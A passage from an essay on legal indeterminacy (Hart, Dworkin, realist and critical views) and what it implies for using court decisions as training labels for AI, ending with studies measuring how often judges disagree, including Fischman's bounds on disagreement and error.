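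If Kennedy is right, an annotator who spends ten minutes on each case will record the law as more settled than it is. Some questions may also look settled only because nobody could pay for the research needed to reopen them, and AI systems that do legal research cheaply could unsettle them.

### Political choices presented as law

Judges can also do the reverse and make an open choice look like something the law requires. Many critical scholars thought this happened throughout the law and helped keep existing inequalities in place. Solum groups their examples by method: courts appeal to tradition and authority, with black robes and raised benches; they conceal whose interests a rule serves; and they treat temporary social arrangements as permanent and natural. Singer argued that judges need the law to look determinate because they would otherwise appear to be making it. *The Paradox of American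 Critical Legalism* (Kennedy, 1997) finds a mixture of "utter faith and utter distrust in law" in the United States.

James Boyle, himself a critical scholar, noticed that this argument conflicts with the claim that law is indeterminate everywhere. If legal categories limit what people can imagine, they should also limit judges, whose decisions are then not completely open. Solum also cites Jay Feinman's doubt that contract law can shape the beliefs of a public that hardly knows it. New law students, for example, arrive every year ignorant of its principles.

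Ken Kress, in *Legal Indeterminacy* (1989), challenged the claim that court decisions are illegitimate if the law is indeterminate. People may have reasons to obey a court, such as consent or fairness to others who obey, even when the law left the judge a choice. Two neighbours who have quarrelled for years over a boundary may have good reason to accept the line a court draws, even if a line a metre to the left would have been equally lawful. This seems a good answer to anyone who thinks such a decision has no authority, but it doesn't excuse a judge who pretends the law required that exact line. A dataset can mislead people in the same way, because the label "violation" leaves out the judge's doubts and any other result the law allowed.

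### Do lawyers agree only because they share a politics?

The best critical reply to the easy cases accepts that they exist but denies that legal rules make them easy. David Kairys argued that judges' similar backgrounds and experiences produce a pattern in their decisions. John Hasnas, a libertarian who shared few of the movement's political aims, reached a similar view in *The Myth of the Rule of Law* (1995). He thought the law contains arguments for either side and that results stay stable because the people who become judges share many moral and political assumptions.

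Shared politics can't explain all of this agreement. If a legislature extends the deadline for appeals from thirty days to sixty, judges will start accepting appeals filed on the forty-fifth day, even though their politics haven't changed. Solum's explanation is that judges consult the rules and try to stay within them. He thinks that critics who deny this need another explanation and haven't given one. Lawyers of every political persuasion also agree that a thirty-four-year-old woman can't become president, even if they would vote for her. They can share a language and professional training without sharing political views. Dalton, who was on the critics' side, saw a further difficulty. If opposed values divide everyone's thinking, as the argument from contradiction holds, it is hard to see how shared values could make decisions predictable.

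Other easy cases fit the critical reply much better. The US Constitution has guaranteed everyone "the equal protection of the laws" since 1868. For about a century, lawyers could be fairly sure that a state law preferring men to women would survive a challenge under this clause. The Supreme Court first struck down such a law in 1971, in a case about an Idaho law that preferred men as administrators of dead relatives' estates. The clause had not changed, and the earlier cases had been easy largely because judges shared a view about the proper roles of men and women.

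For some purposes, shared convention is enough for a stable label. If lawyers agree, whether because of language, training or politics, annotators will produce consistent answers, and a model can learn to give the answers that lawyers expect. But agreement from some of these sources may last longer than agreement from others. People are unlikely to change what they mean by "thirty-five", whereas the opinions behind an equal-protection label from 1950 changed within a generation.

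Why lawyers agree also affects the argument that law has more democratic legitimacy than a company's rulebook. The argument is strong for an appeal deadline that elected legislators chose, and much weaker for an answer that lawyers agree on only because they come from similar backgrounds. Developers could test for this problem by recruiting annotators with opposed political views. Agreement among them would be better evidence that the law is settled than agreement among people who think alike, though it would not be proof.

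## When the rules run out, is there still a right answer?

Even most critical legal scholars accepted that some cases are easy. It is harder to say whether the law has a right answer when competent lawyers have read everything and still disagree. H.L.A. Hart thought that the law then has a gap, which a judge fills by making a choice. If so, some examples in a dataset have no correct label. Ronald Dworkin, his successor at Oxford, thought that one side is still legally entitled to win, even if nobody can prove which. On that view, when two annotators disagree about a case, at least one of them is mistaken.

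### Core and penumbra

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart considers a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly keeps out cars, buses and motorcycles, but it is less clear whether it keeps out bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled uses and a penumbra of doubtful ones, and he called this uncertainty at the edges open texture. Definitions and canons of interpretation can reduce the doubt but not end it, because they also contain general words.

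Lawmakers can't avoid the problem, because they can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the cases they missed. The council that wrote the park rule decided that peace and quiet mattered more than letting people drive through, but not whether they mattered more than a child's fun in a toy car. When a child arrives with one, an official has to choose, and the choice makes the rule's aim a little more definite. The council could have defined a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, but it would then have banned electric wheelchairs without considering them.

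The term "open texture" came from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who used it for the potential vagueness of words in extreme, hypothetical circumstances. According to *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, Hart was mainly arguing, as a matter of policy, that officials ought to have room to choose when they apply rules. If so, a perfect command of English would not remove the penumbra. A language model might learn every recorded use of "vehicle" and still not be able to determine what the council wanted done about toy cars, because the council had no view.

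Hart called the judge's freedom in the penumbra discretion. A judge asks whether the toy car resembles the clear cases in the ways that matter, given the rule's purpose, and can defend the answer with reasons. But good reasons also support the other answer, so the judge is still making a choice, though not an arbitrary one. In *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, Shaw describes a 1956 paper in which Hart had already placed discretion between choosing arbitrarily and applying a definite rule.

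Precedents have an open texture as well. A father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son to do the same leaves the boy wondering whether he must use the same hand or put the hat under the seat. Common sense removes most of these doubts, and Hart thought English courts had produced a vast number of rules from precedent as definite as any statute.

Hart also expected definite answers mainly where lawmakers can use rules. They can do so when few circumstances would change their minds about the conduct, as with killing, where the exceptions are few and fairly easy to describe. They can also do so when people mainly need a common practice, such as driving on the same side of the road. Where the circumstances matter more, lawmakers use standards like "reasonable care" or "a fair rate", which are clear only in extreme cases. Somebody who relied on Hart's theory to build a dataset would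 therefore expect reliable correctness labels for traffic rules and the formalities of selling a house, and far fewer for ordinary negligence claims.

### The scorer's mistakes

Rule-sceptics, among whom Hart counted the more extreme realists, pointed out that rules have exceptions nobody can list in full, that judges decide by hunch and that the highest court's decisions are always final. Hart thought none of this showed that rules don't bind judges. Someone who has promised to visit a friend may break the promise to look after a person who is dangerously ill, but the rule that people should keep promises still holds. Deciding by hunch doesn't show that a judge is ignoring the rules, either. Chess players often move a bishop diagonally without thinking about the rule, but they would cite it if an opponent objected.

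Hart used an example from sport to answer the argument that the law is whatever the highest court says it is. Players can usually keep score themselves, but if they appoint an official scorer whose decisions are final, the score is whatever the scorer records. If the scorer credits a run that never happened, the run counts. It is still a mistake, because the scoring rule hasn't changed and the scorer had a duty to apply it. Hart contrasted this with an imaginary game called "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. In that game the scorer could never be wrong, and the players could only guess what the scorer would choose. Hart thought that supreme courts were like ordinary scorers, whose rulings are final but not infallible. A court could turn law into scorer's discretion by ignoring the rules often enough, if everyone tolerated it, but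 that possibility doesn't show that it has already happened.

Correctness labels and outcome labels can therefore differ in clear cases. But unlike scorers' decisions, courts' decisions become precedents. When a highest court misreads a clear statute, the lower courts have to follow the misreading, so the correct label for the same facts can be different before and after the ruling.

### The murderer's inheritance

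Clear cases are also more open to dispute than the park example suggests. In 1958 the Harvard law professor Lon Fuller asked whether Hart's rule would stop people from mounting a military truck in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle, but the council probably didn't mean to ban memorials. In his first attack on Hart, Dworkin relied partly on a real case with the same difficulty.

In 1880 Francis Palmer, who owned a farm in New York, made a will leaving small sums to his two daughters and most of his property to his grandson Elmer. Elmer knew about the will and feared his grandfather would change it. In 1882, aged sixteen, Elmer poisoned him. He went to a reformatory for murder but still claimed the property, and the daughters sued.

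Judge Earl, writing for the majority of New York's highest court in *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), admitted that the statutes on wills, read literally, gave the property to the murderer, but he ruled against Elmer. He argued that the legislators could never have wanted this result, just as a law in Bologna against drawing blood in the streets didn't cover a barber who opened a vein. He also relied on an old common-law maxim that nobody may profit from his own wrong. Judge Gray dissented, joined by one colleague. He felt the moral force of the daughters' case, but argued that the legislature had laid down exactly how a person could revoke a will, and the victim had used none of those methods. He also argued that taking the inheritance away would add to the punishment the criminal law had already imposed. Other courts had reached similar results. The lower courts had ruled for Elmer, and a North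 Carolina court had let a woman keep a widow's share of her husband's estate after her conviction as an accessory to his murder.

*The Model of Rules* (Dworkin, 1967) treats Earl's maxim as a principle rather than a rule. When a statutory rule requires two witnesses to a will and only one has signed, the will is invalid and there is nothing left to weigh. A principle counts in favour of a result without guaranteeing it. The law sometimes lets people profit from their wrongs. For example, a trespasser who occupies land for long enough can become its owner. In such cases other principles outweigh the maxim, but it remains part of the law.

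If principles are part of the law, judges still have law to apply when the rules run out. Dworkin accepted that judges need discretion in the weak sense that they must use judgement and that somebody must have the final say. He denied that they have strong discretion, which would mean going outside the law for an answer. He also thought principles were a problem for legal positivism, the theory that social facts, such as what a parliament has enacted, ultimately determine what the law is. Hart's version relied on a "rule of recognition", a test that officials share for identifying valid law. Dworkin argued that no stable test could identify principles like the one in *Riggs*, because they bind judges only as long as lawyers and the public go on finding them fair (Shapiro, 2007, *The "Hart-Dworkin" Debate*).

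### Hercules and the argument against gaps

In a 1975 article, Dworkin imagined Hercules, a judge with superhuman skill and unlimited time to weigh all these principles. Hercules knows every statute and precedent in his jurisdiction. He works out which principles best justify them as a whole, setting aside a few decisions as mistakes, and then determines which side those principles favour in the case before him. Dworkin thought real judges were attempting the same thing, though they can do only a small part of it.

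In *No Right Answer?* (1978), Dworkin argued against the view that the law has gaps. A judge must enforce a contract if it is valid and refuse if it is not. Every contract seems to be one or the other, which leaves no room for a gap. Someone who believes in gaps might reply that some contracts belong to a third category, in which the judge may do either. But then the law does have an answer about those contracts, which is that the judge may choose. The believer could instead claim that for some contracts it is neither true nor false that they are valid.

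One reason to think some legal questions have no right answer is that the words of statutes are vague. Dworkin imagined a statute that makes "sacrilegious" contracts void, and two people who sign a contract on a Sunday. The word alone may not settle whether their contract is sacrilegious. But a judge can also ask which reading better fits the statute's purpose and the rest of the law, and that question may have an answer.

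Another reason to doubt that hard cases have right answers is that nobody can prove who is right. Dworkin replied by comparing lawyers to readers of *David Copperfield* who argue about things Dickens never mentioned. One account of David's motives may explain the events of the novel better than another, and a reader can be right without being able to convince everybody else. Dworkin accepted that the arguments in a case could tie exactly, but he thought this would be extremely rare in a legal system with as many statutes and precedents as the American or the British one.

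### Fit and justification

*Law's Empire* (1986) contains Dworkin's fullest account of how Hercules would decide cases. Among the interpretations of the law that fit past decisions reasonably well, the judge should choose the one that shows the law in its best moral light.

One of his main examples is an English case, *McLoughlin v O'Brian*. In 1973 Mrs McLoughlin's husband and children were in a road accident while she was at home. She heard about it about two hours later and went to the hospital, where she saw her injured family and learned that one daughter had died. She suffered psychiatric harm as a result and sued the people responsible for the accident. Courts had compensated people who suffered shock at the scene of an accident, or who came upon it soon afterwards, but not anyone who had first seen the victims in hospital.

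Hercules starts with a list of principles that might explain those decisions. He rejects the idea that people deserve compensation only for physical injuries, because courts had already awarded it for shock. The idea that only people at the scene deserve it matches the decisions well. Hercules rejects it too, because he can find no principle of justice that would make the place so important. He is left with more than one acceptable principle. Perhaps careless people should pay for all the harm they could have foreseen, or perhaps only up to the point where the cost becomes far out of proportion to their fault. He has to choose between these on moral grounds. (The House of Lords ruled for Mrs McLoughlin in 1982.)

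Caputo points out in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025) that machine learning does not produce this kind of fit. A model trained on the earlier outcomes might well learn that claimants win only if they were at or near the scene. Such a model would have matched the decided cases and predicted that Mrs McLoughlin would lose.

### When judges disagree about what counts as law

*Law's Empire* also contains a new objection to positivism. Lawyers sometimes disagree about whether Congress passed a bill, and they can settle that by checking the record. They also have what Dworkin called theoretical disagreements, about which facts make something the law.

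Shapiro illustrates this with *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill*, a 1978 Supreme Court case. A $100 million dam was nearly finished when conservationists sued to save the snail darter, a three-inch fish that lived in the river. Chief Justice Burger ruled that the Endangered Species Act required the government to stop building it. He thought judges should follow the plain words of a statute even when the result is absurd, unless there is strong evidence that Congress didn't want that result. Justice Powell thought judges should avoid an absurd result unless there is strong evidence that Congress wanted it. The two men agreed that the Act was valid, that stopping the dam was a terrible waste, and that Congress had never considered such a case, so more historical research could not have settled their dispute.

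This is awkward for a positivist who thinks that agreement among officials determines what counts as law. On that view, the law ends where the agreement ends, yet Burger and Powell both argued as though the law already had an answer. Dworkin thought they disagreed about which way of reading statutes made best moral sense of the American legal system. Such a moral question can have an answer even when officials don't agree on it.

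### The positivists reply

Hart left an unfinished reply when he died in 1992, and his editors published it in 1994 as a postscript to *The Concept of Law*. *The Debate That Never Was* (Stavropoulos 2017) records that Dworkin presented a paper in response that autumn. In the postscript, Hart admitted that he had said too little about principles but denied that he had ever meant to exclude them. He also accepted that a rule of recognition can include moral tests. For example, judges may all agree that the constitution forbids cruel punishment but disagree about which punishments are cruel. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* shows from the postscript that he kept his main claim, that the law is incomplete and judges have a limited power to make new law where it has gaps.

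Joseph Raz, Hart's former student, was stricter about what counts as law. He held that a standard belongs to the law only if people can identify it from a source, such as a statute, a judgment or a custom, without moral argument. Judges may still have a legal duty to apply standards that are not part of their law. When an English court applies French law to a contract made in Paris, French law does not become English law, and Raz thought the same was true of moral principles that judges had to apply. *Legal Reasons, Sources and Gaps* (1979) locates the gaps where the sources are vague, or where they conflict and nothing determines which should prevail. Raz saw no gap where the sources are silent, because conduct that no source forbids is legal. If he is right about that, annotators can often label conduct "no violation" with some confidence when a thorough search turns up no law against it.

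The philosopher J.L. Mackie doubted that weighing principles always produces a winner. *The Third Theory of Law* (1977) argues that the considerations on each side may not be comparable enough for either to be weightier, even though they are not exactly equal. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether a brilliant mathematician is more intelligent than a brilliant novelist. This is a serious problem for Dworkin's claim that ties are rare. The smallest extra argument for one side should break an exact tie, but in hard cases it usually doesn't, which suggests that the two sides were not exactly equal. Mackie also complained that Dworkin's theory would make the law less certain by making it depend on each judge's moral views.

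Timothy Endicott, another Oxford legal philosopher, argued from vagueness. *Vagueness in Law* (2000) imagines a million people on trial for holding outdoor parties with music loud enough to cause serious distress to the neighbours. The first played it at an unbearable volume, and each of the others played it imperceptibly more quietly than the one before, until the music was inaudible. The court should convict the first and acquit the last, but the law gives it no reason to start acquitting at any particular defendant. The court must still convict or acquit each one, so the fact that courts always reach one of two results doesn't show that the law always determines which. Dworkin could reply that principles of justice fix the point where acquittals should start, but it is hard to believe that they are precise enough to distinguish between two defendants whose music sounded equally loud.

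Positivists can still accept that people disagree deeply about the law. In *Are there any rules?*, Endicott (2001) uses *Riggs* itself to argue that such disagreement is compatible with law being a system of rules.

### Mistaken or insincere judges

These replies work better for principles than for the snail darter dispute. Leiter answered the objection based on that dispute in *Explaining Theoretical Disagreement* (2009). He argues that when judges disagree about what counts as law, there is no agreed test and so no law on the point, and that judges who write as if there were must be either honestly mistaken or insincere. Insincere judges would have the motive Singer described, the wish not to be seen making law.

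Dworkin had already replied to the charge of insincerity by asking why the public had never noticed the pretence, and why Burger would choose such a wasteful result if the law left him free. Shapiro finds neither reply convincing. Most people don't know enough law to notice, and Burger may have wanted to stop other judges from departing from the words of statutes, which could matter more to him than one dam. But Shapiro adds a better reply, which is that law professors have the same disagreements in academic journals, where they have no judicial authority to protect. That leaves Leiter with the explanation that the professors are mistaken too. He considers this a minor problem for positivism, because such disputes make up a tiny share of legal questions and positivism explains the widespread agreement about the rest. Whether the problem is minor depends partly on how common the disputes are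 outside the famous cases that philosophers discuss.

Shapiro suggests that positivists could instead accept that these disagreements are real. Perhaps the right way to interpret statutes depends on what a legal system's designers were trying to achieve and how much they trusted its judges. If they spread power widely and gave officials little freedom, that would suggest distrust, and judges should probably stay close to the statute's plain words. When lawyers disagree about the designers' aims, they are disagreeing about historical and social facts. Shapiro accepts that the evidence may rule out some methods of interpretation but leave more than one possible, in which case the law would be underdeterminate.

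According to Shapiro, positivists have answered the objections Dworkin made in 1967. A review of *Ronald Dworkin*, the book that includes Shapiro's essay, agrees. Leiter goes further and thinks Hart clearly won the debate, but Shapiro thinks it is still open whether social facts alone determine what the law is or moral facts do too.

### Existence and discovery

Etchemendy noticed, when discussing the realists, that whether a right answer exists is a separate question from whether anyone can tell that they have found it. The number of people in London at noon on 1 May 1900 was either odd or even, though nobody will ever know which. *Dworkin, Hart, and the Problem of Theoretical Perspective* points out that a community can agree that a legal question has a right answer while disagreeing about what it is. The 5–2 vote in *Riggs* therefore doesn't refute Dworkin, and a 7–0 vote wouldn't have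 proved that the court was right.

On Hart's theory the two questions are more closely related. A clear case is one that people familiar with the language and the law generally classify in the same way, so annotators can look for clear cases by measuring how often they agree. This measure is imperfect, since the judges in *Riggs* split over the result even though everyone agreed on what the words meant. But annotators have no comparable test under Dworkin's theory, because a hard case can have a right answer that most of them reject.

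Dworkin thought it unfair for a judge to invent a rule and apply it to what people had already done. If one side was entitled to win all along, the judge is only enforcing an existing right. That makes the decision easier to justify, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know in advance what is legal. Pomona College's *Dworkin on Hart* observes that people may be no better able to predict how a judge will weigh principles than what law a judge will make.

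Consulting Hercules might not help much. Caputo thinks it is unclear whether a court of Herculeses would decide cases consistently, since each would rely partly on his own sense of justice. An AI system can read far more statutes and precedents than any judge, which is part of what made Hercules superhuman. But it would still have to choose between interpretations that all fit, and its developers would need something to check those choices against. If they used the decisions of real judges, they would again be using case outcomes as labels.

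### Principles and cases in AI training

Developers face a similar choice when they write instructions for a model. Caputo argues that jurisprudence and alignment have the same structure, because both try to control how powerful decision-makers will apply general language to situations nobody foresaw. Judges work from precedents and models work from training data. Like Tushnet's number series, either may fit more than one rule.

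Caputo compares Dworkin's theory with Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic in which a model gives feedback on answers by applying written principles. The model has to work out what those principles require. Researchers at Anthropic tried replacing a detailed list of principles with a single instruction to do roughly what is good for humanity. The resulting model was better at detecting harmful answers than one trained on human ratings, but detailed principles gave the developers finer control. The model had to interpret "good for humanity" from its training data, and the developers couldn't easily tell beforehand how it would do so. Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, at least has to justify his choice of principles by showing how they fit the rest of the law.

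Other researchers start from cases. A team at the University of Washington collected questions from an online legal advice forum and asked legal experts how an AI system should respond. The experts also identified facts that would change their answers, such as whether the users of a mobile game were children. A language model then produced variations on each case, and members of the public judged the responses to them. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) proposes something similar for people choosing principles for a model. A person who supports a principle of fairness would see examples of it in use and mark the ones that match what they meant. This resembles Hart's account of how precedents gradually fill in the meaning of a rule. The paper acknowledges that a language model may mostly generate typical examples, which need the least clarification.

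Caputo also draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks that lawyers reason mainly by comparing cases and often agree on a result without agreeing on why it is right. Annotators could do the same, and a Hartian and a Dworkinian would probably give most cases the same label. In the remaining, penumbral cases, a Dworkinian annotator is trying to find an answer that already exists, while on Hart's view the annotator is making a new choice that only a court has the authority to make. On Hart's view, then, these labels would lack the democratic authority that makes law attractive as ground truth.

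### What each theory makes of a label

In 2010 lawyers disagreed about whether California's ban on same-sex marriage violated the US Constitution. *Is the Right Answers Thesis Superfluous?* (2010) used this dispute as an example of a question that, on a view close to the positivists', the legal materials left open until the Supreme Court ruled. In 2015 the Court decided that states must allow same-sex couples to marry. On Hart's original account, a dataset made in 2010 should have left the ban unlabelled, and one made after the ruling should label it a violation. On Dworkin's account, the correct label already existed in 2010, and the ruling is strong evidence of it, but not proof. Hart's postscript complicates his position. If the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection is partly a moral test, the legal question may have had an answer in 2010, but only if the moral question has one.

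The realists and critical scholars would have been more interested in who was on the Court. The table simplifies each position and omits the limits that many realists and critical scholars set on their claims.

| View | What a label records | A disputed case before any ruling | The same case after a ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart | What the law requires, in clear cases | No correct label exists | The court's choice supplies one |
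| Dworkin | What the best justification of the law as a whole requires | A correct label exists, but perhaps nobody can identify it | The court may have found it or missed it |
| Realists | How judges behave | A forecast of what a court will do | A record of what the court did |
| Critical scholars | A political choice | Either label is open | The choice that the judges made |

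## How often do judges disagree about the same case?

How much the Hart–Dworkin debate matters for AI training depends on how often judges disagree. The most useful measure would be the inter-judge disagreement rate, which is the share of cases that two judges would decide differently. Researchers usually can't observe it, because only one trial judge hears each case. They have instead counted split votes on courts where several judges sit together, checked how often higher courts overturn lower ones, asked many judges to decide from the same file, and compared judges who receive their cases at random.

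### Split votes

Some courts, including the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, publish how their judges split. In the term that began in October 2025, the Supreme Court decided 57 argued cases with written opinions. Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025* lists 23 of these decisions, or 40%, as unanimous, although in seven of them the justices agreed on the result but not on the reasons. Sixteen cases split 6–3 and seven split 5–4. The unanimous share was 42% a year earlier, according to Truscott and Feldman's *Download the SCOTUSblog Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term*. The Washington Times (2025) noted that this was below the average for the previous two decades.

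These figures overstate how often most pairs of justices disagree, because a single dissent makes a decision non-unanimous. Justices Thomas and Jackson, who agreed least often in the 2025 term, reached the same result in 52% of cases. Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh did so in 95%. The average disagreement rate across all 36 pairs of justices was about 24%.

The Court also chooses its cases, often because lower courts have disagreed about the law. Justice Neil Gorsuch has defended its record by saying that the justices unanimously resolve 40% of the cases that divided the lower courts, according to the Colorado broadcaster KRDO (2026). But counts of argued cases leave out the Court's rulings on emergency applications. Vladeck (2026), in *255. Closing the Book on OT2025*, counts 133 such rulings by the full Court in the same term and describes the divisions in them as uniformly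 ideological.

Judges on the federal courts of appeals appear to disagree much less often. In *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, Epstein, Landes and Posner (2011) found dissents in only 2.6% of the appeals these courts decided between 1990 and 2007, compared with 62% of cases in a sample of three Supreme Court terms. A 2–1 vote on a three-judge panel divides two of the three possible pairs of judges, so if votes always reflected what judges thought, two appeals judges would disagree in fewer than 2% of cases.

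Routine appeals help explain the low figure. Epstein and colleagues found a higher dissent rate, 7.8%, in a sample of 1,025 published opinions from 1989 to 1991. But 85.9% of the appeals courts' opinions and orders in cases decided on the merits were unpublished in the year to September 2025, according to the U.S. Courts website. A dataset of published opinions will therefore probably make the courts look more divided than they are overall.

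### Why judges who disagree may not dissent

Epstein and colleagues, including Richard Posner, who was an appeals judge, argue that judges often keep quiet when they disagree, a habit they call dissent aversion. A judge who dissents has to write an extra opinion. The judges in the majority then have to answer it, and their opinions are about 20% longer when there is a dissent. They may resent the extra work and become less willing to join the dissenter's opinions in future. The dissenter gets little in return, since later courts rarely cite dissents. A judge who mildly disagrees with two colleagues about an insurance contract may well decide that a dissent isn't worth the trouble.

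If this is right, dissents should be rarer where judges are busier and more common where they are further apart ideologically. Dissents should also be more common in courts with many judges, because any two of them sit together less often and have less reason to keep on good terms. Epstein and colleagues found all three patterns in the courts of appeals. Workload may also explain some of the gap between those courts and the Supreme Court, since an appeals judge writes an average of 54 majority opinions a year and a Supreme Court justice only eight to ten. These patterns fit dissent aversion but don't prove it, because a court with a heavy caseload may simply hear more easy appeals.

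Stronger evidence comes from the Supreme Court's private votes, which the justices cast before anyone writes an opinion. Epstein and colleagues cite research finding that at least one justice switched sides between the private vote and the published decision in 36.6% of cases from the 1969 to 1985 terms. Justices who switched generally joined the majority. Justice Byron White moved to the majority in 22.5% of the cases where he first voted with the minority, but moved the other way in only 3.3%. A well-argued draft may have changed some of these justices' minds. Even so, a researcher who counts only the published votes misses the original disagreement.

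Dissent rates also vary between federal appeals courts more than the law can easily explain. Between 1990 and 2007, they ranged from 1.0% in the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, to 4.8% in the Sixth. The DC Circuit had the second-highest rate, 4.6%, which surprised one of its judges, who wrote in *The Behavior of Federal Judges: A View from the DC Circuit* (2015) that the court had been very collegial for 20 years. These courts hear different mixes of cases, but they all apply federal law.

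A judge who might dissent can also affect a case without doing so. If two judges change their decision to satisfy the third, the third no longer has a reason to dissent. The political scientists Beim and Kastellec studied death penalty appeals and found that, for this sort of reason, counting dissents greatly underestimates how much the possibility of dissent matters.

### What it means to affirm a decision

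As evidence that lawyers agree, Boeglin cites a figure that higher courts affirm over 90% of federal trial court decisions. But the source for this figure, U.S. Courts' *Just the Facts* (2016), gives a reversal rate instead, with fewer than 9% of appeals in 2015 ending in a reversal. The other appeals did not necessarily all end in an affirmance.

In the year to September 2025, the appeals courts decided 24,318 cases on the merits, according to U.S. Courts. They affirmed 16,900, or about 70%, and reversed 1,845. They dismissed most of the others or ended them at the stage where a prisoner needs permission to appeal. The official reversal rate, which leaves out cases that began in the appeals courts, was 7.9%. The 70% figure slightly overstates how often the appeals courts fully upheld a decision, because it includes decisions they upheld in part and reversed in part.

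Appeals judges can also affirm a decision they would not have made themselves. They usually decide questions of law afresh, but they overturn a trial judge's finding of fact only if it is clearly wrong. For many procedural rulings and sentences, they overturn the trial judge only if she abused her discretion. Suppose one judge would send a burglar to prison for three years and another would send him for six, and the law allows both terms. An appeals court could affirm either sentence, so two trial judges could disagree like this in every case without either being overturned.

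A high affirmance rate is good evidence that trial judges mostly stay within the limits that appeals courts enforce, but much weaker evidence that they would decide the same case the same way. The rate also depends on who appeals. A prisoner with a long sentence may think a weak appeal is worth trying, and each weak appeal that fails raises the rate and makes trial courts look more reliable.

A reversal also does not always mean that two courts disagreed. In the same year, the DC Circuit reversed 153 of the 176 criminal cases it decided on the merits, or 87%, compared with 7.5% nationally. The most likely explanation is President Trump's pardon in January 2025 of people convicted over the 2021 attack on the Capitol, which left the court nothing to decide in many of these appeals.

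### Giving many judges the same file

Researchers can avoid these problems by asking many judges to decide the same case on paper, as Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge did for sentencing in 1974. They can then measure how often the answers differ and by how much. Because every judge reads the same account of the offence and the offender, any difference must come from the judges' views of the law or of the right punishment, or from how much weight they give each fact. Research on differences between judges' sentences was a major reason for the federal sentencing guidelines.

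But judges may not decide a case from a file as they would in court. Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, lists the usual objections. The judges hear no lawyers argue for either side, they don't have to justify their answers in writing, and they know that nobody will go to prison as a result. Judges who suspect that the findings will support a reform they dislike may refuse to take part. Fischman considers sentencing councils more credible, where several judges separately recommend a sentence for a real offender and then discuss it.

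Some of these objections matter less for someone building a dataset, because annotators who label case summaries also work from paper, hear no argument and affect nobody's life. An identical-file study may therefore predict disagreement among annotators better than among judges in court.

### Judges who receive cases at random

Many courts assign cases to judges at random. Judges in the same court should then have similar mixes of cases, apart from chance, so a large difference in how often they rule for one side must come from the judges. In 1999 James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith reported substantial differences between judges in criminal sentencing. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, reported the same for asylum decisions.

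Two judges who each rule for the plaintiff half of the time may agree about every case or about none, so the difference between their rates does not determine how often they disagree. The data can't show which is true, because each case has only one judge. Fischman's method calculates the smallest and largest amounts of disagreement that fit the judges' rates. If one judge grants a share *p* of claims and another grants a share *q* of comparable claims, they disagree about at least |*p* − *q*| of the cases and at most *p* + *q* or 2 − *p* − *q*, whichever is smaller.

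Suppose a strict judge grants 20% of asylum claims, a lenient judge grants 60%, and both hear the same 100 claims. They disagree least if the lenient judge grants all the claims the strict judge grants, plus 40 more. They disagree most if they never grant the same claim.

| Out of 100 claims | Least disagreement | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges grant | 20 | 0 |
| Only the strict judge grants | 0 | 20 |
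| Only the lenient judge grants | 40 | 60 |
| Both judges refuse | 40 | 20 |
| **They disagree about** | **40** | **80** |

Their disagreement rate is therefore between 40% and 80%. The limit of 2 − *p* − *q* matters when judges grant most claims. If they granted 70% and 80% of claims, they would refuse only 30 and 20 out of 100, so they could disagree about at most 50.

Fischman illustrates the method with two Supreme Court justices whose disagreements can be counted directly. Between the 2000 and 2009 terms, Clarence Thomas voted for the liberal side in 29% of cases and Ruth Bader Ginsburg in 62%. Those rates are consistent with disagreement in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. They actually disagreed in 41%, which is near the minimum, but the true rate won't always be. Fischman expects it to be closer to the minimum when all the cases come from one area of law, because judges are then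 more likely to agree about which claims are stronger.

Researchers can sometimes narrow the range of possible disagreement by dividing the cases into types. If half of a court's asylum claims concern politics and half concern religion, one judge might grant all the political claims and none of the religious ones, while another does the opposite. Both would grant 50% overall, which is consistent with perfect agreement. Their separate rates for political and religious claims would show that they disagree about every claim.

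### From disagreement to error

If every case has one right answer, as Dworkin thought, then whenever two judges disagree about whether to grant a claim, exactly one of them is wrong. The strict and lenient judges disagree about at least 40 claims out of 100, so at least 40 of their 200 decisions are wrong, which is an average error rate of at least 20%. If they disagreed about 80 claims, the rate would be at least 40%. It could be higher in either case, because both judges may be wrong about claims on which they agree.

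The figures don't show which judge is making the mistakes. If the law requires a grant in 20% of cases, the strict judge may be right every time and the lenient judge wrong in 40%. If it requires a grant in 60%, the reverse may be true. Either way, the two judges' average error rate is at least 20%.

Somebody who thinks the law has gaps can reach a lower minimum error rate. If the law leaves 10 of the 100 claims open, neither judge makes a mistake by granting or refusing those. At least 30 disagreements remain about claims with a right answer, so the minimum average error falls to 15%. If the law leaves 40 claims open, it is possible that neither judge makes any mistakes. Fischman plots the minimum error at each level of indeterminacy as a curve. Dworkin would be at one end, with no indeterminacy and the highest minimum error. A strict follower of Holmes, for whom courts cannot make legal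 mistakes, would be at the other. We can't tell from the data which of them is right, but the curve holds on either view.

The method also works for larger groups. Fischman imagines seven judges who grant 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of claims. A randomly chosen pair would disagree about between 21% and 50.5% of cases. The upper limit is no higher partly because three judges can't all disagree with one another when there are only two possible results. If each case has a right answer, the judges' average error rate is at least 12.9%. It can be that low only if the law requires a grant in 30% of cases, which is the middle judge's rate.

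Less disagreement doesn't necessarily mean less error. In another of Fischman's examples, a court has two judges who always agree with each other and are always wrong. When a third judge who is always right joins them, the judges disagree more often but the court makes fewer mistakes. Before the third judge joined, the court's decisions would have given an AI model perfectly consistent but wrong training labels.

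### Asylum claims in New York

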